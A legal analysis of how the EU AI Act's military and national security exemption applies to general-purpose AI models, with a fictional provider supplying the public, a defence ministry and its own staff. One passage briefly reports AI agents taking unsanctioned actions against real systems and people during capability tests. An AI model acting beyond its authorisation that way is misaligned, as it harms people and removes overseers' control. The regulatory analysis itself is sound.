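# General-Purpose AI Models Between Civilian Regulation and National Security Exemptions

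## What is a general-purpose model, and what is a national security exemption?

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The models inside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. A national security exemption is a clause that excludes military, defence or national security activity from a law's scope. EU laws on ordinary machinery and software have such clauses too. They become awkward when consumers, companies, armed forces and intelligence agencies all use the same model. The civilian law then governs the model's maker, while the exemption puts some of its users, and perhaps some versions of the model, outside a civilian regulator's authority.

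The most relevant law is the EU AI Act of 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the EU. Of these, only the EU has a binding law that distinguishes a model from the systems that contain it.

### Models, systems and who answers for them

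Most of the AI that regulators dealt with before ChatGPT was built for one task. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, describe how these task-specific models and general-purpose models are trained differently from the start. A developer who wants software to score loan applicants collects past applications with their outcomes and trains a model to reproduce the outcomes. The developer of a language model instead hides words in a huge body of text and trains the model to fill them in. This is called "self-supervision" because the text itself supplies the answers. To guess well, the model has to form some internal representation of language, which is also useful for many tasks nobody trained it on. Customers can then adapt the model through a shorter round of further training, called fine-tuning, without knowing how the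 developer built it.

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can go into many different products. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives a quicker test with two conditions: the developer used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in training, and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. These guidelines are not binding. Makers of the most capable models have extra duties if those models pose "systemic risk". This means, roughly, a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society that comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread through everything built on the model.

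Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers set by training) and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The Act makes much the same distinction in *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, and gives a user interface as an example of what must be added to a model to make it a system.

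In practice the boundary between model and system is blurry, and a regulator with power over one can miss a problem in the other. Sun and colleagues describe how Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. OpenAI restored the service by adding disclosures, which changed the system, but the data may well have stayed embedded in the model.

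Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Either can be a public body. A ministry that licenses a chatbot fits the definition of a deployer, and one that commissions a system and puts its own name on it fits the definition of a provider.

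For a model, the duties generally begin with "placing on the market", which means the first supply in the EU, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity. The supply can be free, and it can take the form of a download, a physical copy or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's own servers. Systems have a second trigger, "putting into service", which includes supply for the provider's own use. The Act has no such trigger for models on their own, and this causes considerable problems when a company keeps a model in-house.

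People in this field use "dual use" in two ways. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), which concerns military surveillance and targeting, it means that a technology has both civilian and military applications. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns a biology model, the dual-use risk is that releasing the model makes bioweapons easier to develop. The first meaning concerns who the customer is, while the second concerns the harm that beneficial research could do in anyone's hands, civilian or not. A frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability available at the time, can be dual use in both senses, and a rule written for one may not address the other.

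### Why legislatures exempt security work

The EU legislature justified the national security exemption in *Recital 24* of the AI Act mainly on grounds of sovereignty. Under the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, so an EU rulebook for intelligence services would invite a challenge from governments.

This reason is weaker when a private company is involved. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice decided *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about telecommunications companies that had to store customer data for security purposes. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, Verfassungsblog, 2024) interprets the judgment as limiting the treaty's protection to purely governmental activity, so EU law still applies where a state imposes duties on companies in a field that EU law touches. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems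 Not Covered by the AI Regulation* (Constantino and van der Linden, 2025) likewise says the judgment supports an argument that the treaty never required the AI Act to exempt security uses. If these readings are right, the breadth of the exemption was largely a political choice, and a future ruling could narrow it.

Secrecy is a more practical reason for exemptions. Civilian regulation requires documents such as technical files, incident reports and public registers, and a file that lists what a targeting tool fails to recognise would be useful to an enemy. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products, exempts products specifically designed to process classified information. It also does not require anyone to hand over information whose disclosure would harm a state's essential security interests. But secrecy also keeps out people who might find faults. Constantino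 and van der Linden worry about intelligence tools that secrecy policies have kept from being properly tested for cyber vulnerabilities.

Recital 24 also mentions the "operational needs" of security work but does not define them. The drafters were presumably thinking of speed, since an army at war cannot wait for a civilian assessment each time it changes a tool.

The remaining reason is that other law already applies. International humanitarian law governs the use of force, and national statutes govern intelligence services. Constantino and van der Linden cite the Dutch Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017, which requires the Dutch service to ensure that its data are accurate and complete and to use trustworthy algorithmic models. These requirements are close to the AI Act's requirements for civilian systems. The two authors are much less confident about states with a record of questionable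 intelligence practices, and about humanitarian law, where enforcement often comes years after the harm, if it comes at all.

Defence lawyers see a smaller legal gap. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu (2026), in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, that procurement, certification and operational standards are in effect mandatory for military systems. It is hard to know how far this holds across countries, because so many of the instruments are unpublished and outsiders cannot tell an unpublished rule from no rule. Schwab and colleagues left defence out of their comparison for that reason.

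### Why purpose suits a missile better than a model

A legislature can define an exemption for security work by the body doing the work, the object involved or the purpose. Exempting everything a defence ministry does would free the ministry's recruitment software from civilian law but leave a private contractor's targeting tool subject to it. The EU's Machinery Regulation defines its exemption by object, covering machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". The Cyber Resilience Act uses purpose, exempting products developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence. The AI Act goes further by basing its exemption on the purpose of each supply or use, whoever carries it out.

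For a missile guidance program, all of these are nearly the same. The manufacturer knows the purpose before writing any code. The specification sets the kinds of target and the required accuracy, so testers know what to test for. Only armed forces buy it. An inspector could tell from the design alone that the exemption applies, and exempting the program weakens civilian law very little because no consumer will ever encounter it.

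Almost none of this applies to a general-purpose model. The AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. For a general-purpose model, these materials describe an open-ended range of uses. Each customer determines the actual purpose, which can change from one request to the next while the model's parameters stay the same. One copy of a model can therefore be exempt while an identical copy is not. Both copies have the same dangerous capabilities, if any. Schwab and colleagues point out that training establishes these capabilities, every system built on the model inherits them, and no single application reveals them.

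Wang and colleagues would draw a different lesson, because they think law should target uses and impacts. Rules aimed at the model itself can be based on little except size and computing power, which are poor proxies for harm. This argument is fairly persuasive for hiring or lending, where a sector regulator can examine the use. It is much less persuasive for national security exemptions, because a civilian regulator cannot examine the exempt use, and a law that regulated only uses would have nothing left to apply to.

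Commercial incentives may also make the problem smaller than it seems. Vogiatzoglou expects that companies selling to both police and security agencies would have to develop two kinds of system, one that complies with the AI Act and one that does not, and doubts that this would be profitable. If so, security customers might get systems that meet the civilian standard by default. That may hold for specialised systems. But training is the expensive part of a general-purpose model, and both versions can share it, so the second can cost little more than some fine-tuning or the removal of a filter.

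### One model, three routes of supply

A fictional provider will serve as the example from here on. It has trained one frontier model, which it supplies

- (a) to the public, through a chatbot and an API;
- (b) to a defence ministry, on a classified network, with fewer refusals;
- (c) only to its own staff and a few trusted partners, who get a version that nobody else can use.

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack. A ministry may understandably want fewer refusals, since an analyst who asks how a nerve agent spreads may be doing their job. Governments and companies still disagree about how many safeguards a government may ask a company to give up, as the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows.

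Whether the ministry has the "same" model is not clear-cut and depends on what the provider changed. Removing only an outside filter changes the system but leaves the model's parameters as they were. Fine-tuning the model to stop it refusing requests changes the parameters, and under Recital 97 that can produce a new model. The two might look alike to a user.

Supply to staff is the most ordinary of the three. In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) uses "internal deployment" for a provider making a model available within its own organization, temporarily or permanently, and notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Companies can use such models for ordinary office work or to help build the next model. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment. Supply to trusted partners complicates the question further,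 because the definition of "placing on the market" sets no minimum number of customers.

### Four gaps

The security exemption in the example leaves at least four gaps, although people often speak of a single gap. Closing one may leave the others open.

There is an inspection gap when the ministry uses the model for an exempt purpose and no civilian regulator is allowed to inspect that use. Others, such as a parliamentary committee or a military inspector, may still inspect it. The gap can cause problems later if the police start using the ministry's system. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that regulators who first see a system at that point can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data or trained the model.

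A testing gap exists when nobody outside the provider and its customer has tested a version of the model. For example, independent experts may find that the public version reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks. That finding is weak evidence of how the ministry's version behaves, because the provider has removed some of those refusals from it. The in-house version can have the same gap even when no security exemption applies. Testers with security clearance could close the gap for the ministry's version without revealing the ministry's activities to any civilian regulator.

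An information gap can exist even when every version has been tested. For example, the ministry's specialists might discover that the model is unusually good at finding flaws in the software that runs power grids, an underlying ability that the public version shares. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, would want this finding but might never receive it. Likewise, civilian evaluators may find a weakness but have no channel for reporting it to the ministry that relies on the model.

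The AI Act leaves a gap during development, when a model has few or no users. Under *Article 2*, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a provider places a model on the market or puts a system into service, although other EU law does. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. A purpose-based clause does not address this danger, because no one has yet chosen a purpose, and repealing every security exemption would not remove it. Article 2 does keep testing "in real world conditions" within the Act, but the definition is written for a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose and does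 not easily cover a laboratory test that reaches real computers by accident.

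## What does the EU AI Act exempt?

Article 2(3) of the AI Act sets out the exemption for military, defence and national security activity in three subparagraphs. *Article 2 Scope*, a copy of the text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, prints them alongside the recitals that explain them.

The opening subparagraph mostly repeats the treaties. The Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law, and it does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of body a state entrusts with those tasks. This follows Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, the source of the "sole responsibility" rule.

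The main exemption, in the next subparagraph, covers AI systems "where and in so far" someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It applies whether or not the user has modified the system, and whether the user is a public body or a company. The last subparagraph exempts a system that nobody supplies in the EU if its output is used there exclusively for the same three purposes.

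The words "in so far" let the exemption cover an army's use of a system without covering a hospital's use of the same system. "Exclusively" then limits the exemption to each supply or use that has no other purpose. A company that sells a system for both intelligence work and policing has not supplied it exclusively for national security purposes, although the intelligence agency's own use of it may still be exempt.

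### How the exemption grew

The Commission's April 2021 proposal exempted only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Its recital was narrower, covering military use only where it fell within the exclusive remit of the EU's common foreign and security policy. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a position paper from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), criticised even this narrow exemption as vague, because the treaty chapter on foreign and security policy never defines "military purposes".

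The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, added national security to the exemption. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text that the Slovenian presidency circulated that November, changed the phrase to "military or national security purposes", citing Article 4(2), and dropped the foreign-policy limit. The same text would have freed general-purpose systems from all of the Act's requirements, so its drafters had little reason to ask how the military and national security exemption would apply to a product with both civilian and military users.

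France seems to have pushed hardest to keep the addition. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. In November 2022 the French representative told the others that the exemption had to stay "at all costs", and eight more governments backed France at a later meeting. The Council adopted its position unanimously that December. Anna Pingen reported for the legal journal eucrim that the text by then exempted national security, defence and military purposes.

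The European Parliament resisted, and for a while a softer clause looked possible. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note from that October, offered two compromises. One would have stated only that the Act was without prejudice to the states' responsibility for defence and national security, "in line with EU law". The other would have kept the exemption for defence, loosened the wording on national security and cited the relevant case law in the recitals. Either would have given judges an explicit reason to apply the EU court's earlier limits on security claims, but neither is in the final Act. A Parliament source told Maggiore and colleagues that Parliament had lost one of the toughest battles.

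A less noticed change, but a more important one for general-purpose models, is that the final text applies the exemption separately to each supply and use of a system, while the 2021 proposal applied it to whole systems. On a plain reading of the proposal, a chatbot with millions of civilian users could never have counted as "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". The Act would therefore have covered an army that used the chatbot, but the final text exempts the army's use.

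*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It changed two paragraphs of Article 2 and added a new one, but it did not change paragraph 3. In the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 2 Scope*, paragraph 3 has the same three subparagraphs as in 2024.

### The Commission's reading

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published in February, give the fullest official interpretation of the exemption in paragraphs 22 to 28. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

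The Commission confirms that the exemption depends on the purpose of the use, regardless of who the user is. A private firm that does surveillance for an intelligence agency can therefore be exempt. By the same logic, a defence ministry is not automatically exempt, though the Commission does not give that example.

The Act covers systems offered for both exempt and non-exempt purposes, which the Commission calls "dual use" systems, and the provider must make them comply. The Commission's example is a remote biometric identification system, which recognises people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. A company that markets such a system for both law enforcement and national security must meet all the Act's obligations for providers. An intelligence agency that buys the system may still use it outside the Act.

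The Act covers police work even when it protects the public from serious threats. The Commission bases this on the Act's definition of law enforcement, which includes preventing threats to public security. The Act also covers the activities of Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency. The Commission gives no reason for this, but the likely explanation is that Article 4(2) reserves national security to the member states, so EU agencies have no responsibility for it. Covering the two agencies therefore need not conflict with the Commission's rejection of a test based on which body carries out the activity. Recital 23 also applies the Act to EU institutions and agencies when they supply or use AI systems.

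### Who owes what in five cases

The duties for an AI system depend on its risk category. The Act bans some practices outright. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many police tools. These requirements cover areas such as risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties, and most are subject to none. The table shows who must comply with the duties that apply.

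| Case | Does the Act apply? | What the provider owes | What the user owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company sells a targeting tool only to an army | No | Nothing | Nothing |
| A company sells facial recognition to the police and to an intelligence agency | Yes to the sale and the police use, no to the intelligence use | All duties for the system's risk category | The police have a deployer's duties; the agency has none |
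| An army starts using a civilian logistics system | Yes to the civilian supply and use, no to the army's use | The same duties as before | The army owes nothing; civilian users owe what they did before |
| An army lends its image-analysis system to a disaster relief agency | Yes, for the relief work | Nothing for the original military sale | The relief agency must make sure the system complies |
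| A company outside the EU analyses images, and an EU defence ministry uses only the results | No, if the results serve only defence | Nothing | Nothing |

"Nothing" here means nothing under the AI Act. Humanitarian law, national intelligence law and the contract may all still apply.

For now, the gap between the rows is also smaller than it looks. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. Until December 2027, a company that supplies the police does not have to meet most of the duties from which an army's supplier is exempt.

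The bans have applied since February 2025, so the exemption already has an effect. The police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few aims, such as finding certain missing people or preventing a specific terrorist threat. They need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority and must notify regulators of each use. The Act places none of these restrictions on an intelligence agency that uses the same software in the same place for national security purposes.

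When an army uses a civilian AI system, the Act exempts only that use, because the exemption in Article 2(3) applies only "in so far" as the system's use is military. Recital 24 is worded more loosely. Read literally, it would exempt the whole system once anyone used it for military purposes, so one army customer would free the provider from its duties to everyone else. Even under the narrower exemption, the army has no duty under the Act to tell the provider about faults, so the provider may go on certifying the product for hospitals or airlines without learning how it failed in military use.

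The Act is hardest to apply in disaster relief. Under Recital 24, it covers a military system when someone uses it for civilian or humanitarian purposes, even temporarily, and the Commission expects the new user to verify compliance beforehand. A relief agency in the middle of a flood would struggle to do that, because it did not build the system and the documentation may be classified. Constantino and van der Linden expect that most repurposed military systems would be high-risk and would need a CE marking, which certifies conformity with EU product rules. They ask what guarantees that anyone will comply, and what happens if nobody does.

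The law is less clear when the army keeps the system and does the relief work itself. ECNL pointed out during the negotiations that the Treaty on European Union lists "humanitarian and rescue tasks" among the missions of the EU's common defence policy, so an army could argue that relief work is a defence purpose. Recital 24 probably defeats that argument because it gives humanitarian purposes as an example of what is not exempt, though a recital only guides interpretation and carries less legal weight than an article.

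The Act needs a separate clause to exempt outputs because it normally applies to a company abroad if the output of its system is used in the EU. That rule is meant to stop businesses from avoiding the law by contracting work out to another country, and the output clause lifts it for defence and security. A lawyer for the European Parliament's centre-right EPP group complained to Maggiore and colleagues that France could now buy surveillance material from the Chinese government. The clause exempts such a purchase only from the AI Act, but it lets a state outsource an analysis abroad without anyone becoming subject to the Act.

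If the defence ministry later passes the foreign company's analysis to the police, the use is no longer exclusively for defence. But Recital 22 extends the Act to foreign companies only to the extent that they intend their output for use in the EU, and this company may have intended it only for the ministry's defence work. Recital 24 makes whoever uses the system for a new purpose responsible for compliance, but the police are using only the system's output. It is therefore unclear who, if anyone, must now comply.

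### The fictional provider under Article 2(3)

The Act covers route (a) of the running example, the public chatbot and API. The provider keeps its duties even if intelligence officers subscribe. The Act exempts an officer's use of the public chatbot to summarise intercepted messages, but probably not a colleague's use of it to rank job applicants. The provider may be unable to tell these uses apart, but its duties are the same for both.

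Route (b), the version on the defence ministry's classified network, may not be exempt, even though the ministry is the only customer. The provider's removal of some refusals makes no difference, because the clause covers systems "with or without modification". But the purpose must be *exclusively* defence. Ministries also hire people and answer letters from the public, and a general-purpose chatbot is useful for both. If the provider sells it for whatever the ministry's staff need, the sale arguably has both exempt and non-exempt purposes. The system would then fall within the Act, like the facial recognition system in the table, and the provider would have to make it comply.

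The provider can avoid this by stating in the contract and the instructions that the system is only for defence tasks, since both documents help to define the intended purpose. If the ministry still uses it to rank job applicants, Recital 24 makes the ministry responsible for ensuring compliance. The contract wording can therefore shift this duty from the company that understands the model to a customer that may not, and neither has to tell a regulator. Article 2(3) doesn't set out a procedure for claiming the exemption. It also mentions only AI systems, so it is unclear whether the model inside the ministry's system is exempt too.

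### Does the exemption conflict with EU case law?

Plixavra Vogiatzoglou makes the main legal argument against the exemption in a Verfassungsblog article. It relies on the reading of *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) that the treaty protects only purely governmental activity, and on the Court of Justice's older rule that states must interpret security exceptions to EU law strictly. Article 2(3), however, also covers private companies. Vogiatzoglou concludes that the case law arguably overrides the clause, because the Court's interpretation of the treaties is part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above ordinary legislation.

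The history partly supports this. Vogiatzoglou notes that governments responded to the judgment in 2021 by proposing an almost identical exemption in a planned regulation on electronic privacy, before the wording reached the AI Act. They seem to have been trying to regain through legislation what they had lost in court.

In *La Quadrature du Net*, however, EU privacy law already covered the telecommunications companies. The Court rejected the governments' argument that their security aims took their data-storage orders outside that law. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), EU law rules out general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data even to safeguard national security, although the Court left more room where a state faces a serious threat. So a state cannot opt out of an EU law that applies to it, but it does not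 follow that the EU legislature must make every new law apply to security contractors.

The legislature itself set the limits of the AI Act, and nothing obvious in the treaties obliges it to regulate everything it could. The text of Article 4(2) also supports the governments' position. If national security is a state's sole responsibility, it is hard to see why hiring a company to help would change that. Constantino and van der Linden's point that the treaty never *required* the exemption is compatible with this reading, because the legislature was free to grant it anyway.

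The reply seems stronger than the objection on whether the clause is valid, but the case law could still narrow what the clause covers. A court could uphold Article 2(3) and read "exclusively" and "national security" strictly. A contractor on a real intelligence task would then stay exempt, but a government that relabels ordinary border control as national security would not. In its guidelines, the Commission accepts that private operators can be exempt, then in the next paragraph quotes the Court's warning that a security purpose does not release a state from EU law, without resolving the tension. The Court had not yet had a case on the exemption when Vogiatzoglou wrote in December 2024.

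### Where national security ends and public security begins

A strict reading would need a workable line between national security, which is exempt, and public security, which is not. The Court defines national security as the state's interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society, including against activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. But EU law defines public security in similar terms. Vogiatzoglou cites a regulation on non-personal data in which public security also involves a serious threat to a basic interest of society, for example one that could stop public institutions from working or endanger the population's survival.

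The Court distinguishes threats to national security from threats to public security by their nature, seriousness and particular circumstances. In Vogiatzoglou's summary, a threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, while a threat to public security is general and permanent. This distinction might help a judge reviewing a single past operation, but it is of little use to a provider, who has to decide before the sale whether the Act applies and cannot know which threats the customer will face two years later.

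ECNL made the same point about investigative software. A tool that helps trace an organised drug gang will also help trace someone who has made a bomb threat, and its developer will not build two versions. ECNL's other example is Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. It is nominally a national security product, but police forces allegedly used it as well. Institutions overlap too. Constantino and van der Linden observe that people use "national security" to refer to secret services, military intelligence and even police intelligence units.

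Some activities are clearly civilian. The Commission's guidelines cite judgments in which the Court held that road safety and the organisation of the courts are not matters of national security. Many cases fall between these and a terrorist attack, including border management and violent protest, and a government could plausibly classify them as either civilian or national security. The Commission and national authorities have to check these classifications, and Vogiatzoglou expects their approaches to differ from state to state.

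### Civil society's objections

ECNL and seven other groups, including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, feared that governments would use the national security exemption to revive systems the Act bans. They argued that the Act sets basic requirements for accuracy, robustness and security, and that intelligence agencies need working systems as much as anyone else does. They did not ask the EU to take over national security policy, but they wanted each exemption to depend on strict necessity and proportionality, and EU law, including the Charter of Fundamental Rights, to keep applying wherever it otherwise would.

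On the Commission's reading, policing a demonstration is law enforcement and falls within the Act. Later criticism by Maggiore and colleagues goes too far in claiming that police with national security concerns could now "freely" target climate demonstrations with AI surveillance. Even a real national security operation needs a basis in national law, because an exemption from the AI Act does not authorise it. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues much the same, and expects the exemptions to have little effect in practice because constitutional and other national laws protect fundamental rights.

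Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel is less reassured. She said that most national oversight begins only after a violation, and that the people most affected by public-sector AI are often the least able to complain. This is a fair answer to Ekker, because the AI Act's high-risk rules require checks before a system goes into use, and few of the laws he has in mind require such checks for an intelligence tool.

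### What data protection law still reaches

The AI Act leaves EU data protection law in place, and that law may apply even where Article 2(3) excludes the Act's own rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the separate directive for police data have their own national security exemptions, but these are subject to *La Quadrature du Net*. Vogiatzoglou's argument is stronger here because that judgment concerned personal data and companies that EU privacy rules covered. On this reading, EU data protection law and the Charter both apply if an internet provider or a police force first collected the data.

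For the fictional provider, much then depends on who collects and processes the data. If the ministry's own staff run the model on its classified network and analyse only data that its intelligence service collected, data protection law probably does not apply. If the ministry instead feeds the model phone records from a telecommunications company, or the provider's engineers process the ministry's files on the company's servers, the case for applying EU law is much stronger. The European Convention on Human Rights binds every EU member state in either situation. It has no general exemption for national security, although the Council of Europe's newer convention on AI does.

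These laws protect people whose data the system processes. A data protection authority could ask whether the ministry had a lawful reason to search someone's phone records, and whether the results about that person were accurate. It would have no obvious power to ask how well the ministry's version of the model writes malicious code, because that ability can be dangerous without involving anyone's personal data.

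## Do the EU's duties on model makers survive military use?

Chapter V of the AI Act covers dangers that data protection law does not. It requires the provider of a very capable general-purpose model to assess whether the model could help someone make a weapon or attack a power grid, and to reduce the risk. If these duties still apply when the provider also sells to a defence ministry, the exemption in Article 2(3) leaves a smaller gap than it first appears to.

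The EU's duties on model makers probably do survive military use if civilians can also use the model. But no court has ruled on the question, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not mention military, defence or national security use.

### Systems and models in Article 2

The main exemption in Article 2(3) covers "AI systems", while the exemptions for scientific research in Article 2(6) and for development before release in Article 2(8) cover "AI systems or AI models". Lawyers normally assume that a legislature means different things when it uses different words in neighbouring paragraphs. On that reading, the main exemption covers the ministry's system but not the model inside it.

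The rules on open-source software support the view that a model provider's duties survive military use. Article 2(12) exempts most open-source *systems*, and Chapter V has its own, narrower exemption for open-source *models*, which a provider loses if the model poses systemic risk. The legislature thus wrote an exemption for model makers where it wanted one, and Chapter V has no similar clause for military customers. Under Recital 97, the rules for models still apply when a model forms part of a system, so building the model into an exempt targeting tool should not end the provider's duties.

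The omission of models from Article 2(3) could still be an oversight, though the Digital Omnibus left it in place. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no changes to paragraphs 6 or 8 either. This is only weak evidence that the omission was deliberate, because the amendment was meant to simplify the Act and had little to do with defence.

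Practitioners have mostly written about systems or products rather than models. Lutz Abel's *IT-related legal challenges for defense companies with dual-use products*, another law firm's guide, advises defence companies with civilian customers that they must generally comply with the Act in full. Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, told Besliu that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. Recital 24 does address them, but his comment would be fair if applied to models.

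### The sovereignty objection

Under the first subparagraph of Article 2(3), the Act may not affect member states' competences over national security. This rule is not limited to AI systems, so a government could argue that it also covers models, and that a company building a model for the government's intelligence service has no duties to the AI Office.

The scope of the argument depends on what counts as affecting a competence. If any burden on a supplier counted, a company could escape Chapter V for its public chatbot by signing one contract with an intelligence agency. The separate exemption for systems would also be largely redundant for national security, because the opening subparagraph would already exempt every supplier to a security service, without the limits that "exclusively" and "in so far" impose. A court is unlikely to accept either result.

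The objection is much stronger when a duty would interfere with a specific government decision. Suppose the AI Office asked for the results of tests on a classified network, or told the provider to restore refusals that the ministry had asked it to remove. The AI Office would come close to deciding which tools a state may use for its security. Most plausibly, the duties would still apply to the model in general, but not where they conflict with government decisions like these. This is an inference from the text, and a court could draw the line elsewhere.

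### What Chapter V requires

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU.

Under Articles 51 and 52, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model it considers equivalent. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold, even if training is still under way.

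The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but the European Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason. A model that could help with a serious cyberattack stays classified as posing systemic risk, no matter how reliably it refuses such requests. This matters to security customers because a ministry may well receive a version that has the capability but does not refuse.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. The AI Office gained the power to enforce Chapter V in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for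 information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests that month, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of these models.

Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* counts more than twenty signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

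Under the safety and security chapter, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. For the first risk, the provider asks whether the model would make it much easier for a malicious actor to develop or use such a weapon, or would make the harm much worse.

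None of these assessments covers whether an army's own use of the model is lawful. Chapter V deals with dual use in the biologists' sense described in the opening section, which concerns what the model could do in the wrong hands. A provider could meet every duty in the chapter and still supply a model used for unlawful strikes.

### Does the example model reach the threshold?

Suppose that the fictional provider's model has 400 billion parameters and that the provider trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For large language models of the usual design, the European Commission accepts the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training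 procedure corrects its errors. The result is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations,

or 3.6 times the threshold. The Commission lets estimates be wrong by up to 30%, but that makes no difference here, since 30% less would still be 2.5 × 10^25. With this many parameters, the provider would have had to stop at about 4.2 trillion tokens to stay below 10^25. The true total would be somewhat higher than 3.6 × 10^25, because the provider must also count later fine-tuning and the computation it used to generate private training data.

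This calculation does not depend on the model's purpose. A model for an army and a model for a search engine get the same number if they are the same size and trained on the same amount of text.

### When a defence contractor fine-tunes the model

Suppose a defence contractor obtains a copy of the parameters and fine-tunes the model for intelligence analysis. The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. For the example model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

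The contractor will not come anywhere near this. If it trains all 400 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of reports and intercepted messages, it uses

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^10 = 2.4 × 10^22 operations,

which is 0.2% of the limit. It would need 5 trillion tokens to reach it. If the contractor does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit falls to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The fine-tuning is still less than 1% of that.

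So the contractor probably has no duties under Chapter V, and its finished system is exempt if it serves only defence purposes. But computation is a poor measure of how much the contractor has changed the model. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes very little computation, yet it could increase the risk more than training it on a trillion tokens of extra text. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the contractor as a provider because the systemic risk has changed significantly, but the Commission would then have to answer the sovereignty objection.

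The original provider may have to answer for some of what the contractor does. The Commission shifts responsibility at the one-third threshold on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, and a provider that gives its parameters to a defence contractor can easily foresee that the contractor will remove the model's refusals.

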